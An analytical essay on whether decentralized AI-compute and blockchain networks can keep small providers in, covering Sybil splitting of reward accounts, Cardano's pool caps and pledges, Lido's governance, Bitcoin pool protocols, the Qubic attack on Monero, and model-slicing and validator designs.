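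Mining pools that guarantee their members' pay need savings to survive a run of bad luck, and a company that guarantees uptime needs them for similar reasons. The hardware it uses can still belong to many owners. Hyperbolic draws on about 30 neoclouds, so if they all supplied the same amount, it would take 16 of them to exceed half of the total supply. But customers would still rely on Hyperbolic alone for the contract and the software that allocates their machines, so the contract and allocation layer has a coefficient of 1.

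### Where small providers can compete on price

Running a finished model suits small providers, as generating attempts for reinforcement learning does, because each machine can work alone if the model fits on it. If a machine fails, the customer can send the request elsewhere. The same is true of batch work, such as labelling a million images overnight, where an hour's delay may not matter. In these cases the customer cares less about the audit and the guarantee and more about a lower price.

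Akash Network has advertised savings of 70 to 85 per cent compared with SageMaker, Amazon's managed AI service. The comparison favours Akash because SageMaker includes much more than hardware. In the first quarter of 2026, new leases on Akash rose 27 per cent to 43,540, while lease revenue fell 45 per cent to $253,250. Revenue per new lease fell from about $13 to less than $6, which suggests that small customers were arriving while larger ones left or spent less.

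By May, daily revenue was well above its first-quarter average of about $2,800. Overclock attributes the increase to its sales work at a time when GPUs were scarce. Much of the demand probably went to the data-centre GPUs Overclock had under contract, so the recovery is only weak evidence that small owners were earning more.

In February 2026, Akash tried to bring in smaller owners by opening early access to Homenode, which lets people offer a single powerful computer from home. According to Akash Network's *Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices*, they won't need specialist skills or several servers. Homenode is meant to attract cards such as the RTX 5090, but a month before the launch, Overclock had limited its own supply of that card to a single eight-GPU node because demand was low.

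Large companies want this work too. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how Prime Intellect's engineers used more than 2,000 AI agents to rewrite a program over two weeks. The agents processed over 200 billion tokens, all through the company's own inference service. Neoclouds also sell their idle hours through marketplaces such as Hyperbolic, so people with gaming cards at home must compete with data centres that can also afford to sell spare time cheaply.

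## Rules meant to keep small providers in

Small providers don't have to offer the lowest prices if a network's rules favour them. The network can pay large accounts less per GPU, cap the weight given to any account, or refuse the hardware that large companies buy. Blockchain developers have already tried most of these rules. Nearly all of them apply to accounts rather than owners, and in a permissionless network one owner can open many accounts.

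### How owners escape a lower rate

Suppose a network pays an account with x GPUs an amount f(x), where f(0) = 0 and each extra GPU adds less than the one before, so that f is concave. An owner who spreads x GPUs evenly over n accounts receives n · f(x/n). By concavity,

f(x/n) ≥ (1/n) · f(x) + (1 − 1/n) · f(0) = f(x)/n,

and therefore n · f(x/n) ≥ f(x).

An owner who splits GPUs among several accounts never earns less than by keeping them in one, and earns more if each extra GPU in an account adds less to its reward than the one before. The same holds when accounts share a fixed pot, because splitting increases the owner's claim and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

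Suppose a network pays each provider in proportion to the square root of the number of GPUs it has. One company has 100 GPUs, a smaller one has 25, and 75 people have one each.

| Owner | Proportional pay | Square-root pay, nobody splits | Square-root pay, largest owner opens 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with 100 GPUs | 50% | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| Company with 25 GPUs | 12.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
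| 75 people with one GPU each | 37.5% | 83.3% | 41.7% |

After splitting, the large company earns more than it would under proportional pay, mostly at the expense of the smaller company that kept one account. The public list would show 176 accounts, none with more than 2.8 per cent of the pay.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) prove a more general result in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*. Suppose a network pays out its whole reward, ignores participants' names, and lets nobody gain by splitting or merging accounts. If participants care only about average income, it must pay in exact proportion to contribution. Paying in proportion to the square of contribution also stops splitting but encourages owners to merge.

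If participants dislike risk, no rule for awarding a random prize meets all these conditions, which helps explain why miners form pools. Dividing every reward exactly among participants, instead of drawing a winner, avoids this problem and treats large and small accounts alike. But it doesn't offset the advantage of providers that can buy chips or borrow money more cheaply.

To favour small owners, a network has to make it expensive to split hardware across several accounts. The simplest way is to charge a fee per account, and Motepalli and Jacobsen derive how high it must be. If pay is proportional to the square root of hardware, stopping an owner from splitting in two takes a fee of at least 41 per cent of what that owner earns with one account. Someone with a ten-thousandth as much hardware earns a hundredth as much, so the same fee would be 41 times their income. The network could charge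 only for second and later accounts, but then it would need a way to identify who owns each account.

Tests for separate hardware can expose fake GPUs, but an owner with 100 real GPUs can still open 100 accounts and pass every test. Pay is then roughly proportional to the number of machines again.

The remaining option is identity checks. Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, define a "Sybil cost" as the extra amount one owner pays to run several nodes, compared with several owners running one each. An ordinary fee doesn't count because it is the same in both cases. They prove that without a Sybil cost, a network is very unlikely to become well decentralized when wealth is unequal, and they knew of no way to impose one without a trusted party.

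Their standard requires participants to have nearly equal power, so a network with 20 unequal but independent owners would fail even though it might be decentralized enough for most purposes. Motepalli and Jacobsen list proof of personhood, which checks that each account belongs to a different human being, as one remedy. It might limit splitting, but a company could pay people to lend it their accounts.

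### Cardano's limit on pool size

The proof-of-stake blockchain Cardano has run the longest large test of a reward cap. Its token holders delegate to stake pools, and the protocol stops increasing a pool's reward once its stake passes a set limit. *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools* (2018), the paper that set out the design, explains the cap by showing that if a pool's return per token keeps rising with its size, no stable outcome has more than one pool. In simulations, everyone soon delegated to the same pool.

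Since July 2020, Cardano has capped the amount of its token, ADA, on which a staking pool can earn rewards, according to *Balancing Participation and Decentralization in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (2024). The cap equals the ADA in circulation divided by a target number of pools, k. Liu, Makarov and Schoar (2026) report in *Competition in Crypto Staking* that k rose from 150 to 500 in December 2020, which lowered the cap and pushed delegators out of pools that exceeded it. The cap is now about 77 million ADA.

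The designers knew that a cap may lead some operators to run several pools, as the University of Edinburgh's *Pool splitting behaviour and equilibrium properties in Cardano rewards scheme* (2022) acknowledges. Registering another pool requires a refundable deposit of about 500 ADA, or $125 at the 25-cent price that Cardano's developer, Input Output, used in 2026.

Many operators did this. *Where stake concentrates across the pool population* (Henin, 2026), an analysis from Input Output, groups pools by owner using names, metadata and shared servers. Among pools large enough to produce blocks reliably, 83 entities ran 449 pools with 76.7 per cent of the stake. The top five entities, which include Coinbase and Binance, had 25.7 per cent, and the top ten had 39.1 per cent.

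With these figures, it takes between 15 and about 24 entities to exceed half of that stake. Counting each pool as a separate party would raise the number to nearly 140. The true number may be lower still, because Henin's method doesn't link pools to the same owner if each runs on separate servers.

Fifteen or more is much better than Bitcoin's two or three pools, but the cap may not be the reason. Ethereum has no such cap, and in May 2023 it took 20 parties to exceed half of its stake if Lido's operators are counted separately, or three if Lido is counted as one. Cardano has also been losing independent operators. Input Output's *SPO incentives* reports that the number of productive pools run by single-pool operators fell from 555 to 291, and their share of the stake fell from 39 to 24 per cent.

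Another rule puts small pools at a disadvantage. Every pool must charge a fixed fee of at least 170 ADA per five-day period, halved from 340 in late 2023. By Henin's estimate of rewards, the minimum fee takes about 8 per cent of the income of a pool with 3 million ADA but 0.3 per cent for a pool at the size limit, so delegators earn more in a pool that is nearly full.

### Pledges as a cost of splitting

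Cardano's protection against operators splitting into many pools was the pledge, which is the operator's own coins locked in a pool. Pools with larger pledges receive a bonus, so an operator with many pools must spread its coins thinly across them or forgo the bonus. Pledged coins earn at most 0.68 per cent a year from the bonus, while ordinary delegation earns about 2.3 per cent. Of the 48 entities big enough to fill a pool, 42 pledge almost nothing. Liu and colleagues found no consistent response from delegators when a pool changed its pledge.

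*Pledge Leverage-Based Staking Rewards*, by Liesenfelt, Wiley and colleagues, proposes replacing this weak incentive with a hard limit. A pool would earn rewards on at most L times its pledge, and 100 is one suggested value for L. At that value, an operator with 1 million ADA could earn on at most 100 million ADA however many pools it opened, which would remove the reward for endless splitting.

The proposal would still do little for decentralization. A separate evaluation by Henin (2026) cites a simulation in which the number of independent entities rises from about 159 to about 160. The limit would also cut rewards for 84 per cent of productive stake. If nobody changed their behaviour, delegators' average yield would fall from 2.27 to 0.44 per cent. Input Output has some interest in finding fault with a rival plan because it is working on a successor to the current scheme, but the simulation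 was done by the proposal's supporters.

An AI network could deter cheating by requiring a deposit for every GPU and keeping the deposit of anyone who submitted bad work. The deposit per GPU would be the same for everyone, but a large company can borrow the money more cheaply than a small provider.

### Other caps, and subsidies

Sokoto and colleagues review related rules that several blockchains have tried. Sui limits each validator to 10 per cent of the voting power, though an owner with more than that could run two validators. Polkadot stopped paying some of the token holders who backed already popular validators. The minimum stake needed to earn anything became high and unpredictable, and most small holders moved into pools. EOS paid its elected block producers roughly equally, and large holders responded by forming voting alliances.

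Lui and Sun simulated a cap on stake in Bittensor, set at the 88th percentile of wallets, that ignored any stake above that level. The cap raised the proportion of wallets needed for a majority from 1 or 2 per cent to about 20 per cent. Gentler rules, such as square-root or logarithmic weights, only doubled or tripled it.

But in the simulation, nobody responded to the cap by opening new wallets. A Bittensor subnet has a limited number of places for validators, which go to the accounts with the most stake. Under a simple cap, a holder with 40 times the capped amount could regain its full weight by splitting its stake across 40 of those places, which would probably push out small validators the cap is meant to help. The cap remains a proposal.

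Subsidies avoid the splitting problem if someone chooses the recipients. On Solana, a programme run by DoubleZero directs 3.1 per cent of the stake to validators in under-represented places such as São Paulo and Singapore. Another, from Firedancer, directs 1.9 per cent to validators that run its alternative software. An AI network could favour small providers in the same way, but whoever chose the recipients would gain power over the network.

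### Lido's vote against a limit

A dominant party could also limit itself, as GHash.io promised to do in 2014. In mid-2022, when Lido had nearly a third of staked ether, holders of its governance token rejected a limit on its share, with more than 99 per cent of votes cast against it. Opponents argued that exchanges would take the stake Lido turned away, which was a reasonable concern. But the voters also stood to gain from Lido's growth, because part of its fee goes to the treasury they control.

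The following year, several smaller staking services, including Rocket Pool, promised to stay below 22 per cent. None was close to that size, so the promise did not restrict them. Lido's share later fell to about a fifth without such a limit, because new investors wanted a different product.

Lido has since adopted a different protection, which lets holders of its staking token delay a governance decision they oppose so they have time to withdraw their ether first. An AI network could copy this more easily than a voluntary limit. Providers would get advance notice of a change to the pay rules and could leave before it took effect. This would make concentrated power harder to abuse, though it wouldn't make the network less concentrated.

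### Letting miners choose their own transactions

Bitcoin developers have tried to give miners the steady income of a pool without giving an operator power over blocks. P2Pool, launched in 2011, had no operator. Its members kept a second, faster blockchain that recorded each member's recent work. When any member found a Bitcoin block, the block paid everyone on that record.

P2Pool never attracted more than a small part of Bitcoin's hashrate, and it gradually fell out of use. Members had to run their own Bitcoin node, small miners' payments could be too small to be worth the fee to spend them, and income was less regular than in a large pool. A later version for the cryptocurrency Monero has lasted longer, but only a minority of Monero's miners adopted it.

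Stratum V2, a newer protocol for communication between miners and pools, keeps the pool operator but optionally lets miners choose transactions. The miner's own node drafts a block, and the pool checks the draft and pays for work on it as usual. The pool OCEAN has its own similar system, called DATUM.

Few miners use either option. In April 2025, b10c put OCEAN below 1 per cent of the hashrate and DEMAND, another pool where miners draft blocks, at zero. In the October 2026 count, OCEAN, WhitePool and unidentified miners together found 47 of 1,008 blocks, so OCEAN's share of blocks was still below 5 per cent. Braiins helped to design Stratum V2, yet it is one of the pools suspected of relaying AntPool's drafts.

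Guaranteed pay is probably part of the reason. A pool that promises a fixed rate loses money if a member's draft leaves out transactions with high fees, so it has little reason to let members write their own drafts. Members have little reason to write them either, because running a node takes effort, their rate stays the same, and everyone shares the benefit of a network that is harder to censor.

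This remedy doesn't transfer well to collective training. Bitcoin miners can work on blocks with different transactions, and the network will accept whichever block comes first, but nodes training one model have to apply the same updates or they end up with different models. A rental marketplace could use the idea more easily, with one company guaranteeing a hardware owner's income while the owner still chooses which jobs to run.

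### Monero and the Qubic campaign

Monero's developers tried to keep specialized mining machines out. After Bitmain announced a machine for Monero in 2018, the developers changed the mining algorithm so that the machine no longer worked, and changed it twice more within a year. Most of the hashrate disappeared after the change of March 2019, which suggests that specialized machines had quietly returned. In November 2019 Monero adopted RandomX, which makes miners run small random programs that suit ordinary processors and need about 2 gigabytes of memory.

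Monero's mining algorithm, RandomX, kept mining on ordinary computers practical for years. It did not prevent large pools, because small miners still joined them for a steady income. The pool MineXMR had about 44 per cent of Monero's hashrate in early 2022, before it closed that August. Bitmain began selling a machine for RandomX in 2023.

Qubic, a blockchain project that describes its mining as AI training, exposed another weakness in 2025. It recruits people with ordinary processors, and from about May it had them mine Monero part of the time. It used the proceeds to support its own token and paid the miners in that token. When the token's price was high enough, they earned more this way than by mining Monero directly. The Monero mining did not train any AI model and only helped finance the project.

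On 12 August, Qubic announced that it had reached a majority of Monero's hashrate, after a reorganization in which its blocks replaced six found by others. As critics pointed out, this didn't prove a majority. Qubic was using selfish mining, in which a miner keeps new blocks secret and releases them later to displace other miners' blocks. In the standard model, a selfish miner with only 28 per cent of the hashrate would displace six or more blocks about once a day.

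Qubic's average share during the attacks was 23 to 34 per cent, with no sustained majority, according to a later reconstruction from Monero's network and Qubic's own pool data. The attacks still disrupted Monero. In September, a reorganization replaced 18 blocks and reversed more than 100 transactions, although Monero users normally treat a transaction as final after ten blocks.

Ordinary hardware let small miners join, but it also let an outside project hire them away with its own token. Bitcoin mining machines do nothing else, so an attacker can't recruit them from other industries. The same GPUs can serve almost any AI network, so these networks are exposed to the same tactic. A project with a temporarily expensive token could hire much of a smaller network's compute within days.

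### Admitting only consumer GPUs

Pluralis tested a hardware rule for AI by barring most data-centre cards from its Pluralis-8B training run. The run showed that a network can train a model with cheaper cards, but many of those cards were probably in servers. Like RandomX, the rule limits the type of hardware people can use but not the amount, so a company with a warehouse of gaming cards would qualify.

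The rule is also hard to enforce against someone who alters the software. One B200 has the rated speed of about ten RTX 5090s and enough memory to imitate about five. Testing all five accounts at once wouldn't expose the B200 if it could finish all their work in time. Under the rule, the network also loses the efficiency of newer hardware, which makes it harder to keep up with companies that use the best chips.

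### Splitting the model

Dividing a model into slices lets providers with less memory take part. Avraham and colleagues also present it as a way to stop any participant from taking the whole model, though the operator of Pluralis-8B had machines in every slice.

Opening every slice to outsiders wouldn't be enough to protect the weights. If a network assigned nodes at random to seven slices, an owner with 20 nodes in separate accounts would have a 70 per cent chance of having at least one in every slice, and so a complete model. With 30 nodes, the chance would be 93 per cent.

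Avraham and colleagues also point to a technique called Unextractable Protocol Models, in which the network regularly changes the numbers on both sides of a boundary between slices so that the changes cancel out. If one slice multiplies its output by a matrix T, the next multiplies its input by T⁻¹, and the model behaves as before. Someone who copies the first slice today and the second tomorrow gets two pieces that don't fit together.

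This makes it harder to collect a model gradually, but an owner with a node in every slice at once could still copy matching pieces. Pluralis-8B did not show that it could keep the weights from a determined group of participants, so the protection remains a proposal for large open runs.

### Several independent validators

A network can take the median of several validators' scores so no single validator decides which updates count. With five equal votes, it takes three validators to control the result. Bittensor uses a stake-weighted version of this, but the number of parties needed to control the result depends on who owns the stake.

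Extra validators also cost money. If each one needs as much hardware as a training node, a network with 20 training nodes uses about 5 per cent of its compute on one validator and 20 per cent on five. Validators can avoid this cost by copying each other's scores. Bittensor lets subnets keep scores encrypted for a while to make copying harder, but this works poorly if the scores change slowly. In Covenant AI's early tests, the ranking of nodes was fairly consistent, so copying old scores might have worked almost as well as computing new ones.

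Lui and Sun simulated another change, paying Bittensor miners partly by their "trust" score. In the strongest version, the correlation between trust and pay rose by 0.36, which was almost bound to happen once the score was part of the pay formula. Because trust measures how far validators agree on a miner, the change could give validators with a majority of the stake even more influence.

### Open weights and the freedom to leave

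If an operator publishes the model and code, participants who dislike its decisions can continue the work elsewhere. This is practical because they can build on a finished model without repeating its original training, as Prime Intellect did when it built INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 from models that Chinese companies had released.

Leaving in the middle of a run is harder because the departing group would need the full training state (about eight times the size of the weights) and everything else the operator provides. An operator could make this easier by publishing complete checkpoints throughout the run. None of the five large runs with outside compute had to continue without its operator.

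Published checkpoints don't make small providers cheaper, and a large company can use them just as well. But they limit what an operator can demand, because participants can leave without losing all their work. With unextractable weights, contributors might keep more of the model's commercial value within the network, but anyone who left over a dispute would have to start again without the model.
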